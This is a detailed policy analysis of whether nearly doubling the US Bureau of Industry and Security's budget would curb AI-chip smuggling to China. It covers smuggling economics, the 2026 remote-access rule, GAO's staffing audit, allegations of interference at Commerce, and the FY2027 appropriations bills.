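Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Ignoring other costs, a smuggler who sells at twice that price could lose half of all shipments and still break even, and one who sells at 1.5 times could lose a third. An extra 5% risk of seizure would therefore raise prices a little but would not make the trade unprofitable.

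Epoch AI cites two newspaper investigations from 2024. One found more than 70 distributors, and the other nearly 100 shops, that claimed to sell restricted chips. Closing one seller would make little difference if the others can buy from the same source.

There may be far fewer sources. Super Micro and Megaspeed account for almost 90% of the alleged computing power in Epoch AI's list of diversion cases. Large schemes are easier to notice, so the real trade is probably less concentrated than the list. But if even half of the chips come through a few companies, a single good investigation could prevent far more than 5% of the diversion. Arrests can also do more lasting damage than seizures. Smugglers can order more servers, but they would find it harder to replace an executive who could get suspicious orders approved inside the manufacturer.

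### Chips that Chinese companies can buy legally

Some buyers may be able to get chips legally, without smugglers. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for licences to export certain chips to China. One condition in the Federal Register caps total shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what its maker ships to customers in the United States. The policy covers chips such as Nvidia's H200, which the Institute for Progress expected to remain highly useful for advanced AI throughout 2026.

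If licensed sales grew to that limit, stopping a smuggled H200 would achieve much less, because the buyer could get one legally. Licensed sales have been small so far. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China under the new licences by November 2026. Buyers also want newer chips that the licences don't cover. In 2025 the most sought-after smuggled chip was the B200, from the generation after the H200.

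McGuire points out that Chinese companies can also legally buy restricted chips inside the United States. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) found that at least two Nvidia customers in California had Chinese owners. BIS agents can investigate if the chips later leave the country illegally, but a larger enforcement budget can't stop a sale that the rules allow.

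### Renting computing power abroad

Until November 2026, the most important alternative was renting chips. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, as the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains. A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore use the same chip in a data centre in Malaysia.

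Chinese companies rented chips remotely on a large scale. Megaspeed rented servers to Alibaba and other Chinese firms. In March 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Fortune (2025) summarised, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models there and take them home. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. As long as renting was legal, stopping a shipment might only have moved the buyer's work to another country.

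On November 19, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of this route with a rule that it says is meant to prevent companies from using foreign data centres to get around the limits on physical shipments (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries.

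"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the limit applies to the combined capacity of linked data centres that operate as one. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for exports of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for American companies.

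The rule strengthens the case for more enforcement money in two ways. Buyers who lose a smuggled shipment will find it harder to rent a replacement, so each chip that BIS stops should matter more. BIS also has much more to check. An officer can count servers in a warehouse, but finding out who is using them over the internet requires customer records, contracts and technical data. A Chinese company might still rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected providers and stay below the threshold at every one. If BIS lacks the staff to look for such arrangements, large customers may simply split their orders.

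### The budget covers more than chips

The calculations above compare the whole $179 million with chips alone, but semiconductors are one of hundreds of categories that BIS polices. Some of the new staff would work on keeping aircraft parts from Iran or electronics out of Russian missiles. Leaving out the value of that work makes the increase look less cost-effective than it is.

Spending part of the budget on other goods also means that fewer people would work on chips. If half of the money went to other goods, the chip half would cost $89.5 million and would need to prevent only 2.2% of a $4 billion trade to match its cost, but it would have half the staff. Advocates can't count the full $179 million toward catching chip smugglers and then add the benefits of the other cases.

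### Do the controls help at all?

All of this assumes that keeping chips from China benefits the United States. Some people doubt that, mainly because the controls give Chinese companies a reason to buy from domestic chipmakers. Mills (2026), in *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling*, reports that Chinese firms held 41% of their home market for AI accelerator servers in 2025, while Nvidia's share had fallen from about 95% in 2022 to 55%. China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell to 9% in fiscal 2026. On this view, the United States is giving up revenue that could pay for research while helping to create a competitor.

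Better enforcement would then make things worse, because every smuggled Nvidia chip that BIS stops is a possible sale for Huawei, the leading Chinese supplier. The controls may also provoke retaliation. China threatened countermeasures against the remote-access rule, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). A full accounting would have to include the cost of any retaliation, which could easily exceed BIS's budget.

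Market shares are weak evidence for this view, however. Chinese firms can gain market share even if China ends up with much less computing power than it would have had. It matters more whether they can make enough good chips to replace the ones they can't import, and analysts disagree about this. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, concluded that Huawei was on track to make more than enough dies, the pieces of silicon inside chips, to supply a large domestic market. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that even under very aggressive assumptions, Huawei would produce about 5% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and 2% in 2027.

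These findings can be reconciled. Huawei can make a lot of dies and still fall far behind, because each die is less powerful than Nvidia's and a finished AI chip also needs advanced memory that China has struggled to produce. As long as that remains true, Huawei can't replace most of the chips that BIS stops, so enforcement reduces China's computing power. If Chinese factories overcome the memory shortage, the same agents could stop just as many chips but reduce China's computing power by much less.

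## The 2025 audit and the argument that money is not the main limit

Extra money stops illegal chip exports only if BIS can turn it into trained staff who are free to pursue their cases. Some critics doubt that it can. Their best evidence on planning comes from GAO, which reported in June 2025 that BIS could not show how it had calculated how many staff it wanted.

Senator Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, had asked GAO to review BIS's resources and its handling of licences. Over 16 months, GAO examined 11 years of budget requests, analysed staffing and workload data, and interviewed officials. It compared BIS's practices with the federal government's guide to workforce planning, which advises agencies to plan two or three years ahead.

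### What BIS could not document

BIS last made a plan for its whole workforce in 2016. It estimated what its staff did, how often they did it and how long each task took, then recommended how to grow from fiscal 2018 to 2022. GAO found no mention of the plan in the budget requests for those years. BIS officials could not confirm whether anyone had used the plan after 2017, because the people who had worked on it had left.

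In 2021 the consultancy Deloitte estimated the workload and staffing needs of the new supply-chain office, but not those of Export Enforcement. As a result, the supply-chain office, which does not catch smugglers, had the best-documented staffing needs at BIS.

In March 2024 BIS said in what it called a workload assessment that it needed more enforcement staff and technical experts. BIS told GAO that the staffing numbers came from a model that analysed current work, forecast demand and identified gaps. When GAO asked for the analysis, BIS sent material that did not include the model or clearly explain the results. BIS also described the numbers as highly preliminary, so GAO left them out of its report. BIS gave GAO no documentation of how it had chosen the number of positions in its annual budget requests.

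GAO studied requests only up to fiscal 2025, so it did not assess the request for 193 agents. BIS did give Congress a reason for that number, the caseload per agent, though not a strong one.

### What a staffing model would show

To build a staffing model, an agency lists what its staff do and estimates how often each activity will come up and how many hours it takes. It multiplies the two estimates for each activity, adds up the results, and divides the total by the hours one person works in a year to get the number of staff it needs. GAO also recommends allowing for risk, involving the people affected and checking the data.

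In an invented example, agents handle 1,000 new cases a year at an average of 300 hours each and 2,000 leads at 20 hours each. That is 340,000 hours, or 189 agents working 1,800 hours a year. If the average case takes 450 hours instead, BIS needs 272 agents. The additional 83 agents would cost about $40 million a year at the $485,000 per position in the latest request. That difference comes entirely from the average hours per case, which BIS has not given Congress.

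End-use checks show why hours matter. If the 11 export control officers had made all 1,509 checks in fiscal 2023, each would have averaged about three per working week. Visiting teams average about 14 a week per agent. At $485,000 per position, staff time costs at least $3,500 per check by a resident officer and under $800 per check by a visiting team, excluding travel.

The comparison is unfair to resident officers. Visiting teams make quicker checks, but they also need time to prepare, and a resident officer can return to a suspicious address. BIS wants more officers abroad, but without figures for the time each kind of check takes, Congress can't tell whether more officers or more trips would catch more diversion.

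The agency's estimates of what it needs have also changed. In 2024 BIS told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that it needed about $75 million more a year for its enforcement mission, plus a one-time $100 million for information technology. The annual increase would have raised its budget to about $266 million. The administration now wants $450 million. New controls and better evidence of smuggling may explain some of the difference, but BIS has not published a workload analysis that connects the two figures.

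BIS may still need more people, and a proper staffing model might show that it needs more than it has requested, especially since it often trims its requests to fit spending limits. But claims about cost-effectiveness depend on how much extra work the money would buy, and BIS can't estimate that reliably without knowing how long the work takes.

### Is planning pointless when budgets are unstable?

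BIS told GAO that "volatility in the fiscal environment" and its recent reliance on other sources of money, such as the emergency funding for Ukraine, discouraged it from forecasting beyond the next annual request. The complaint about volatility is understandable, because the White House withheld $20 million of the agency's 2025 budget.

Unstable budgets change how many people an agency can afford but not how long a task takes, so BIS could use one staffing model to plan for several possible budgets. Because its budget could be anywhere from $171 million to $303 million, BIS needs to know which jobs to fill first more than most agencies do.

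The Commerce Department accepted GAO's recommendation to develop a long-term workforce plan, but in December 2025 it told GAO that it did not plan to respond further to any of the audit's recommendations. Four months later, Lutnick asked Congress for another 290 agents. GAO still considers the workforce plan recommendation valid and lists it as open.

### Could BIS absorb rapid growth?

At the end of fiscal 2024, about 9% of BIS's positions were vacant. GAO described the vacancies as evenly spread, but only their numbers were similar across offices. About 8% of Export Enforcement's positions were vacant, compared with 17% in the supply-chain office, which was new and had grown very quickly. Export Enforcement could also have trouble filling positions if its budget rose as fast.

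BIS kept its enforcement vacancies down partly by moving 26 temporary staff into permanent jobs. It had hired them with the Ukraine money under an exemption from the usual federal hiring rules, and it used a separate fast-track authority to keep them. Similar exemptions could speed up a future expansion.

Enough people will probably apply to be agents, but training them takes time. Gregory Dunlap, the former head of the Los Angeles field office, told Export Compliance Daily in 2025 that a job announcement might attract thousands of applicants. He said that new agents could need months or longer to learn the export rules well enough to carry out an investigation, and that agents with heavy caseloads take years to finish complicated cases. An agent hired in early 2027 might not finish a major case until 2029 or later.

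Most field offices have 10 to 12 agents, who cover several states. Adding 290 agents to the roughly 150 that BIS had in mid-2025 would give a typical office about 20 newcomers, or nearly two for each experienced agent. If training took up a fifth of the experienced agents' time, BIS would lose the equivalent of 30 agents' work in the first year, before most of the newcomers could make up for it. That loss is a good reason to spread the hiring over several years, but a weak argument against hiring at all.

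BIS also has to keep its experienced staff. Dunlap left in May 2025 to join the law firm Akin. Two former federal prosecutors who spent years on export controls and related work at the Justice and Commerce departments have started a firm, according to Law360's *Ex-DOJ, Commerce Dept. Leaders Open Export Controls Shop*. These examples don't show that departures are unusually common, and BIS does not appear to have published how many enforcement staff have left since 2025. But tougher enforcement probably makes staff harder to keep, because companies that fear large fines will pay more for former officials' advice.

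Specialists may be harder to find than agents. In *BIS and the U.S.-China Competition*, written testimony to Senate appropriators, Hammond (2024) cited a House committee's finding that BIS had a single in-house Mandarin speaker, a number that had since risen to two. Hammond argued that BIS needs an unusual range of skills, including deep knowledge of the chip supply chain and of how Chinese buyers evade the rules. At $485,000 per position, two more Mandarin-speaking analysts would cost less than $1 million a year. If BIS still has so few, those two analysts could easily contribute more to enforcement than the last two of 290 agents.

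Agents also need engineers' help, which Dunlap said they typically have to get from Export Administration in Washington. Dunlap expected cases to move faster if BIS hired technical experts for the enforcement side. Criminal cases need prosecutors as well. If BIS tripled its agents and the Justice Department assigned no more prosecutors to export cases, many of the new cases could end up waiting for a prosecutor.

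### Allegations that Commerce held back its own investigators

Former officials have made the more serious charge that the department's leaders stopped agents from pursuing chip cases. In CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026), insiders accuse Lutnick and senior aides of interference. Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026) quotes the CBS finding that dozens of investigations into alleged transfers of Nvidia chips to China nearly stopped in 2025. Frustrated investigators reportedly began sending cases to the FBI.

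If the allegation is true, hiring more agents in 2025 would have done little to stop chip smuggling, because the existing agents lacked permission rather than time. But it remains an allegation, and some chip cases continued. BIS helped lead the investigation that produced the Super Micro indictment in March 2026.

The department also gave some agents other work. Raw Story's *Lutnick's 'completely inappropriate' move put chip-smuggling cops on security duty* (2026) summarises a report by The Atlantic that BIS agents had joined Lutnick's personal security detail. Two former officials said three or four agents did this at a time, which would be 2% to 3% of the agents BIS had in mid-2025. A Commerce official replied that some agents had helped temporarily while Lutnick faced the most serious credible threats in the department's history, and that BIS staffing had increased, but gave no staffing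 numbers.

The Atlantic also reported that public export penalties had fallen to about half their 2023–24 annual rate since Lutnick took office. This presumably refers to the number of penalties, since their total value rose steeply in 2025. Fewer but larger penalties could reflect a sensible choice of cases, so the decline does not prove interference. In November 2026, Commerce's inspector general began reviewing the department's oversight of chips, and Lutnick is due to testify about Nvidia on December 17.

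### Powers that BIS left unused

The idea that BIS could do more with what it has is older than these allegations. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations asked Congress for more money for BIS in December 2024, but four of the subcommittee's five recommendations concerned powers BIS already had.

BIS can require chipmakers to include particular safeguards in their export compliance programmes, but it chose to publish best practices and review a company's programme only on request. Between the start of fiscal 2022 and May 2024, it reviewed the programmes of four semiconductor-related companies. The subcommittee had separately examined four large chipmakers whose parts kept turning up in Russian weapons: AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments. As of September 2024, none fully followed the best practices.

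BIS defended the voluntary approach as faster and more flexible, because it could ask a company for something specific without first writing a rule that suited both manufacturers and distributors. The subcommittee agreed that the four chipmakers responded quickly to such requests, but thought companies of their size should have taken some of the steps without being asked. It also thought BIS had grown too dependent on their goodwill. BIS had worried that the subcommittee's own requests for company records would discourage cooperation, and so asked Congress to scrutinise the industry less.

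The subcommittee wanted regular outside reviews of compliance programmes, modelled on the independent audits that money-transfer businesses must have of their anti-money-laundering controls. If companies hired the reviewers, BIS could cover far more firms without many new staff. But honest exporters would bear the cost, and BIS would still need people to read the results and act on them.

It also criticised BIS for being too cautious about concluding that a company knew of a violation. BIS can impose heavier penalties for knowing violations, and its rules count awareness of a "high probability" of a violation as knowledge, so a company can't avoid those penalties by ignoring obvious warning signs. But BIS acknowledged that it had never brought a case on that basis.

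On fines, the subcommittee pointed to the law against bribing foreign officials. In 2008 the German company Siemens agreed to pay $800 million in US penalties, when the previous record under that law was $44 million. Many companies then invested in stronger controls. Axelrod announced in January 2024 that BIS would soon impose larger penalties, but the subcommittee found that it imposed none in the next 11 months.

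BIS has since acted on some of this criticism. In July 2025 it fined Alpha and Omega Semiconductor $4.25 million over exports to Huawei. Export Compliance Daily reported that BIS faulted the company for having reason to know of a violation, which includes being aware that one was highly probable. Much larger settlements with Cadence and Applied Materials followed. BIS reached the first two of these three settlements before Congress had approved any new agents, which supports the view that it could do more with its existing staff. But agents had probably been working on the cases for years, so the new policy may explain less of the change than it appears to.

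Criticism of this kind came from both parties. Michael McCaul, then the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, found that BIS approved sensitive exports to China too readily and was reluctant to penalise violators, according to AJOT's *Key Republican slams lax enforcement of China tech trade curbs*. Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who led the Senate investigation, wrote in a letter quoted in ABC News' *US effort to curb China's and Russia's access to advanced computer chips* both that Congress must give BIS more resources and that BIS should already have been using its powers fully.

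Blumenthal's position seems right, because the value of an agent depends partly on what the agency does with the agent's findings. For example, Nvidia chips worth billions of dollars had reached Megaspeed by November 2025, but BIS did not add the company to its trade blacklist until November 23, 2026. BIS may have needed that time to gather evidence, but if it already had enough, more investigators would not have led to an earlier decision.

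### Borrowing intelligence officers

BIS might also get more out of its agents by borrowing staff from intelligence agencies. Chung (2025), in *To Win the AI Race, Bolster Export Control Enforcement With Intelligence*, proposed placing about 10 specialists from agencies such as the CIA and the National Security Agency alongside BIS enforcement staff. Chung, a former intelligence officer, argued that BIS usually gets intelligence as separate reports, often after a violation, and that specialists working there every day could map smuggling routes and expose shell companies before chips ship.

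The group could supply names for the Unverified List, which identifies foreign firms whose legitimacy BIS cannot confirm. It could also look for weaknesses in the rules by planning an evasion scheme as a Chinese buyer might. It could declassify selected warnings for exporters. Chung suggested placing the group in the existing Export Enforcement Coordination Center, which mostly keeps agencies from interfering with one another's cases.

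Chung thought agreements between the agencies would be enough to start, without a new law or extra money. The proposal would be cheap for BIS but not for the government as a whole. If the specialists cost as much as BIS positions, 10 of them would cost almost $5 million a year, and their home agencies would lose their work. A permanent group would also need secure offices and computer systems, which Chung wanted Congress to fund.

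Companies may share less with BIS if they fear that spy agencies will see their commercial secrets. Chung proposed keeping the staff who receive company reports separate from those who work with intelligence officers, and having inspectors general check that they stay separate. Intelligence agencies must also avoid anything that resembles spying for the benefit of American companies, so Chung wanted clearer guidance on what they may do.

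A harder problem is that Commerce has to both promote and restrict exports. Chung hoped that better intelligence would allow narrower restrictions and so reduce the conflict. It might, but a better report about a large buyer may not change the minds of officials who are unwilling to act against it. The proposal is most promising where BIS lacks information, and it could be tried with 10 people before Congress paid for hundreds.

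Some lawmakers would rather rely on technology. A bill called the Chip Security Act would require advanced chips to include a way to verify their location. Dunlap doubted that companies were ready and expected many false alarms, each of which BIS would have to investigate. In that case, the technology would increase the need for agents, at least at first.

### Agents or guidance?

Critics in industry and at think tanks worry that BIS is focusing on punishing violations and doing less to help companies avoid them. Powers (2026) made this case for CSIS in *Mind the Gap* in November, and set out four steps to keep compliance manageable as BIS engages less with industry. The new rule on remote access to chips makes the concern more pressing, because exporters must find out who is using a foreign data centre and whether it exceeds the limit.

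Guidance can be a cheap form of enforcement. JD Supra's *BIS issues guidance on addressing diversion risk* describes several kinds of letters and requests BIS uses to warn companies about particular foreign buyers. Companies that receive them generally have to resolve the warning signs or apply for a licence before selling. One letter to a large distributor could stop many shipments without an agent opening a case.

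Guidance does little to stop people who already know they are breaking the law, such as the men who allegedly moved serial numbers onto replica servers. Defenders of large fines point out that honest companies also follow advice more readily when they expect penalties. Axelrod, duRivage and Fang (2025), in *Action Steps To Prepare For Ramped Up Export Enforcement*, responded to Lutnick's promise of tougher enforcement by urging companies to prepare. That is some evidence that the threat gets attention, although lawyers who advise on compliance have an interest in taking it seriously.

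Hiring more agents need not reduce guidance to companies, since agents also visit them to explain the rules. Dunlap expected a larger budget to bring many more of these visits, including to firms that had never dealt with BIS. Smaller companies might benefit most, because in Dunlap's experience they were less likely to understand that ignoring a high probability of a violation counts as knowing about it. But agents can make these visits only if managers give them the time.

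Guidance can also make later cases easier to prove. In May 2025 BIS warned companies about diversion tactics and against dealing in goods when they know a violation has occurred or is about to occur. A lawyer quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Former BIS official chip guidance signals significant increase in compliance expectations* (2025) said even sophisticated financial firms needed to catch up on export controls. A company that receives a specific warning about a buyer and sells anyway will struggle to argue that it did not know, so agents may need much less time to build the case.

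## The fiscal 2027 request to nearly double the budget

In April 2026, the administration requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal 2027, up from $235 million. Less than three months earlier, Congress had granted well under half of the much smaller increase BIS wanted for fiscal 2026. In its budget, the White House describes the extra $215 million as the largest investment in the bureau's history. The House Appropriations Committee has backed the full amount, and its Senate counterpart has drafted a bill with most of it. By early December 2026, neither bill had become law, and BIS was still funded at its 2026 level.

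### Where the $215 million would go

The request covers 1,077 positions in total, including existing staff. The itemised increases add up to 448 positions. At least one law firm mistook the total for the number of new jobs. Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027* refers to "the addition of 1,077 full-time employee positions".

| Purpose | Increase ($ millions) | New positions | Cost per new position |
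|---|---|---|---|
| Special agents (290) and support staff (23) | 151.9 | 313 | $485,000 |
| Staff to generate leads and help prosecute cases | 27.1 | 57 | $475,000 |
| Engineers and other technical experts | 11.7 | 38 | $308,000 |
| Tariff investigations | 19.8 | 40 | $495,000 |
| Not itemised | 4.5 | – | – |
| Total | 215.0 | 448 | $480,000 |

The first two rows are for Export Enforcement. Kessler told Congress that its budget would rise by $179 million, from $122 million to $301 million, and its staff by 370 positions, from 299 to 669. The $27.1 million for leads and prosecutions is what remains of the budget increase after paying for the agents and their support staff.

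Enforcement would get 83% of the new money. Most of the rest would go to Export Administration, partly for engineers who support enforcement cases. The supply-chain office would get no increase, because Kessler expects its workload to stay steady.

The $19.8 million for tariffs has little to do with stopping illegal exports. Under a law called Section 232, BIS investigates whether imports threaten national security, and the president can impose tariffs if they do. Sheppard Mullin counts 12 new investigations since January 2025, on goods from timber to robots. Kessler argued the money was worth spending because the tariffs had prompted hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. Even if the tariffs did prompt that investment, it would not show how much another 40 analysts would add.

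Torres (2026), in *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*, puts the enforcement budget at about $255 million, $46 million less than Kessler did. BIS splits its budget into a defence-related part and a commercial part, and Torres's figure probably covers only the first. The defence-related part would then be 85% of Kessler's figure, close to the 82% ($158 million of the $192 million for enforcement) in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025).

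### How many of the agents would work in the United States?

BIS also wants to raise the number of enforcement officials abroad from 25 to 65. These 40 officers must be among the 370 new enforcement positions, most likely among the 290 agents, because the agents, their support staff and the 57 people for leads and prosecutions already account for all 370. Sheppard Mullin treats the $151.9 million as paying for the 40 officers as well. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026) list the officers separately from the agents, as if they were additional.

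That would leave about 250 new agents for the United States, still enough to meet the target BIS set a year earlier of cutting the average caseload from 23 to between 6 and 10. BIS had about 150 agents in mid-2025 and could have added at most 39 at home with its 2026 money, so another 250 would bring the total to about 440. Each agent would have about 8 cases if they shared the same 3,450, or about 10 if a third of the leads waiting in 2025 also became cases. With those extra cases, the 193 agents in the 2026 request would not have been enough to meet the target, so the new request fits BIS's own argument better. It may also be larger than BIS needs, since the doubts about whether its cases are comparable with the FBI's apply as much to 440 agents as to 343.

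Adding officers abroad could do more to increase what BIS sees. Its 11 officers abroad averaged at most 137 end-use checks each in fiscal 2023. At that rate, 40 more could add about 5,500 checks a year, several times the 2023 total. The gain would probably be smaller, because visiting teams made some of the 2023 checks and BIS presumably posted its first officers where there was most to inspect.

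The new request also has a better balance between agents and the people who find cases for them. Of its 370 enforcement positions, 80 are for people other than agents and overseas officers, compared with only 15 of 226 in the 2026 request. Sheppard Mullin describes the 57 people for leads and prosecutions as analysts in BIS's Office of Enforcement Analysis. They could help agents choose between leads, though they would mostly have to use the old data systems.

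BIS would still have fewer engineers per agent. If it has hired no engineers since mid-2025, adding 38 would give it 71 for about 440 agents, or one engineer for every six agents instead of one for every 4.5.

### What a new position would cost

The amount requested per new enforcement position rose about 3%, from $469,000 in the 2026 request to $484,000 in the 2027 request, so nearly all of the growth in the total request comes from the larger number of new positions.

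New staff cost more than existing ones, though. The enforcement budget per position was $348,000 in fiscal 2024 and $408,000 in fiscal 2026, and would be $450,000 under the request. BIS pays for some of what a new agent needs only once, such as a vehicle, equipment and training. If the 370 new people each cost the 2026 average after their first year, they would need about $151 million a year, and about $28 million of the $179 million would be a one-time expense. If they each cost $484,000 every year, Congress would be committing to the full $179 million every year, before any pay rises.

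### A larger bureau in a smaller department

The administration wants to nearly double BIS's budget while cutting the Commerce Department's overall. According to the Congressional Research Service, the department's budget would fall by 12.4%, to $9.7 billion. That total includes $600 million for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which the administration wants to move into Commerce from the Labor Department. Excluding the two bureaus, the department would lose about a fifth of its budget.

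The White House would close two agencies, one that funds projects in poorer regions and another that supports minority-owned businesses. It would cut $1.6 billion from the operations, research and grants of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which forecasts the weather and manages fisheries, and $993 million from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It would also close some trade promotion offices in foreign markets it considers low-value, while sending 40 more BIS officers abroad.

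These choices are consistent with the administration's view that Commerce should concentrate on enforcing trade policy, but the case for a larger BIS budget doesn't imply cuts to the rest of the department. The increase for BIS is about a tenth of what the rest of the department would lose, so Congress could fund it and still reject most of the cuts.

### Who lobbied for the increase

On April 22, Americans for Responsible Innovation sent a letter urging the leaders of both appropriations committees to fund the request in full. Its president, Brad Carson, praised Trump for proposing the increase and cited the Justice Department's recent cases as evidence that smugglers had taken billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China.

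The letter also called for "long-overdue modernization of BIS's technical infrastructure", which is not among the itemised increases. Americans for Responsible Innovation therefore supported the full request partly for something the request might not fund. BIS could still use some of its regular budget for new systems.

On the same day, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a set of bipartisan bills to tighten the controls themselves. Bloomberg Law's *AI Export Control Measures Aimed at China Gain Steam in US House* (2026) reported that the White House and industry were likely to object, and that industry was already worried about new limits on selling chipmaking tools. Chip companies can accept a bigger enforcement budget more easily than a new limit, because enforcement costs companies that follow the rules very little and hinders competitors that break them.

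### What Congress asked Kessler

Kessler defended the request before the House Foreign Affairs Committee on July 14. The committee oversees BIS but doesn't set its budget, and House appropriators had approved the full amount two months earlier. The hearing mattered more as a test of whether members trusted BIS to use the money.

Kessler mainly argued that the agency's enforcement staff were spread too thin, and he said the enforcement unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". He can't have meant this literally, since a hundredfold increase would take its budget to $12.2 billion, more than the House committee wants to give the FBI. The request would slightly more than double the unit's size. Kessler's prepared testimony contains no estimate of how much diversion the extra staff would prevent.

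Members of both parties were more interested in how BIS was using its existing powers. They pressed Kessler on why BIS had added nobody to the Entity List since October 2025. According to Legis1, a political news service, critics in both parties saw the freeze as evidence that enforcement had come second to trade diplomacy with Beijing. As part of an agreement with China, the administration had also suspended for a year, until November 9, 2026, a rule that would extend the list's restrictions to affiliates of listed companies.

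A shortage of staff can't explain the freeze, because BIS made 465 additions to the list in 2023 on a budget of $191 million. A larger budget could help BIS prepare more listings, but the department would still have to be willing to publish them. BIS did blacklist the cloud provider Megaspeed in late November 2026, two weeks after the suspension was due to end.

Bill Huizenga, a Republican, asked about May 31 guidance that appeared to let Chinese companies keep Blackwell chips, Nvidia's most advanced generation covered by the controls, even if they had obtained them through smuggling or a loophole. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to using export controls as leverage in trade talks. Kessler also confirmed that Nvidia had begun shipping H200 chips to China. He described the quantity as very small, though BIS had approved licences for about $10 billion worth.

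Other members raised problems that 290 agents would do little to solve. Young Kim, a Republican, worried that Chinese companies could obtain American-designed chips through chip manufacturers' foreign subsidiaries, and asked about getting Japan and the Netherlands to match US controls on chipmaking equipment (Office of Rep. Young Kim, 2026). Solving either problem depends largely on rules and diplomacy. Julie Johnson, a Democrat, questioned the lack of protection for people who report violations (Office of Rep. Julie Johnson, *Johnson in Committee*, 2026). Such protection might bring BIS better leads at little cost.

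Members also complained about slow licensing. Sheppard Mullin pointed out that the request includes nothing specifically for the licence backlog. More agents could add to that backlog if their investigations led companies to apply for licences they would previously have gone without.

### Doubts about who would spend the money

Nine days after the hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren used a legal power to demand information from the administration about what she called its failure to enforce the controls on AI chips, according to *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026), a press release from the Senate Banking Committee's Democrats.

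In December, Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, alleged in an interview with Caputo and Curi (2026, *Top Republican alleges larger Nvidia China scandal*) that Kessler had helped Nvidia get around the controls and had failed to act on suspected smuggling. The Commerce Department disputed this, pointing to the steep rise in penalties in 2025 and to charges against more than 300 people and five corporations, according to International Business Times' *'The Spy Is Really One Of The Smallest Parts'* (2026).

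Those totals show that enforcement as a whole has not stopped, but they don't disprove an allegation about one company. The largest case of 2025 concerned Cadence's chip design software, and a department could impose record penalties on other companies while treating Nvidia leniently. Mast's allegation is unproven, but if it is true, the most useful change would be new leadership at BIS.

Neither party has treated these doubts as a reason to refuse the money. That is understandable, because a cut would hurt the investigators, who are not under suspicion. Congress could instead attach conditions to the increase, such as regular reports on how long chip cases stay open and why BIS closes them.

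### Why Democrats voted against a bill that funded BIS in full

The House Appropriations Committee approved $450 million for BIS on May 13 in its bill for Commerce, Justice and the science agencies. The vote was 32 to 28 along party lines, according to Bloomberg Government's *Commerce-Justice-Science Bill Gets Committee Nod* (2026).

Despite their disagreement, both parties on the House Appropriations Committee describe BIS favourably. The Republican majority's *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026) presents the increase as a way to safeguard American technology and support Trump's export control strategy. In their summary of the bill, the Democrats describe BIS as an agency that keeps sensitive technology away from hostile countries. Republicans can support BIS as a tool against China, and Democrats can support it while arguing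 that the administration is too lenient with Nvidia.

But BIS would receive less than 0.6% of the money in the bill. Democrats objected to much of the rest, including cuts of $1.8 billion to the National Science Foundation, $1.3 billion to NASA's science programmes and $285 million to the agency that investigates gun trafficking. The bill also contains provisions on abortion, guns, diversity programmes and the census that few Democrats would vote for. Dropping the whole increase for BIS could have restored only about an eighth of the science foundation's loss.

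BIS may not be competing very directly with the science agencies for money. The House committee divided its $77.3 billion into $7.2 billion for defence-related work and $70.1 billion for everything else. In the 2026 request, 79% of the BIS budget counted as defence-related. At the same share, about $355 million of the $450 million would come out of the $7.2 billion, where the main rival for funding is the FBI's national security work.

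The House bill would do little to keep new export cases from waiting for a prosecutor. Export Enforcement's budget would grow by 147%, while the budget of the US attorneys, who prosecute most federal crimes, would grow by about 5%, or $128 million for all kinds of cases.

### The Senate's figure

The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), dated November 12, includes $414.2 million for BIS. It would provide 83% of the increase BIS requested, compared with less than a fifth in the committee's proposal a year earlier.

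The draft would do so without the House bill's cuts to science. It would keep the National Science Foundation's budget about level at $8.8 billion and raise NASA's slightly to $24.9 billion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. That should make it easier for Democrats to support, which matters because spending bills normally need 60 votes in the Senate.

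The committee's figure is $179.2 million above the 2026 level, almost the same increase that Kessler requested for enforcement. This could be a coincidence, but it suggests that the committee accepted the enforcement request in full and left out the money for engineers and tariff investigations. If BIS spent the money that way, 33 engineers might have to support about 440 agents, or about 13 agents per engineer. Saving $11.7 million on engineers could then waste part of the $152 million for agents, because more cases would wait for technical assessments.

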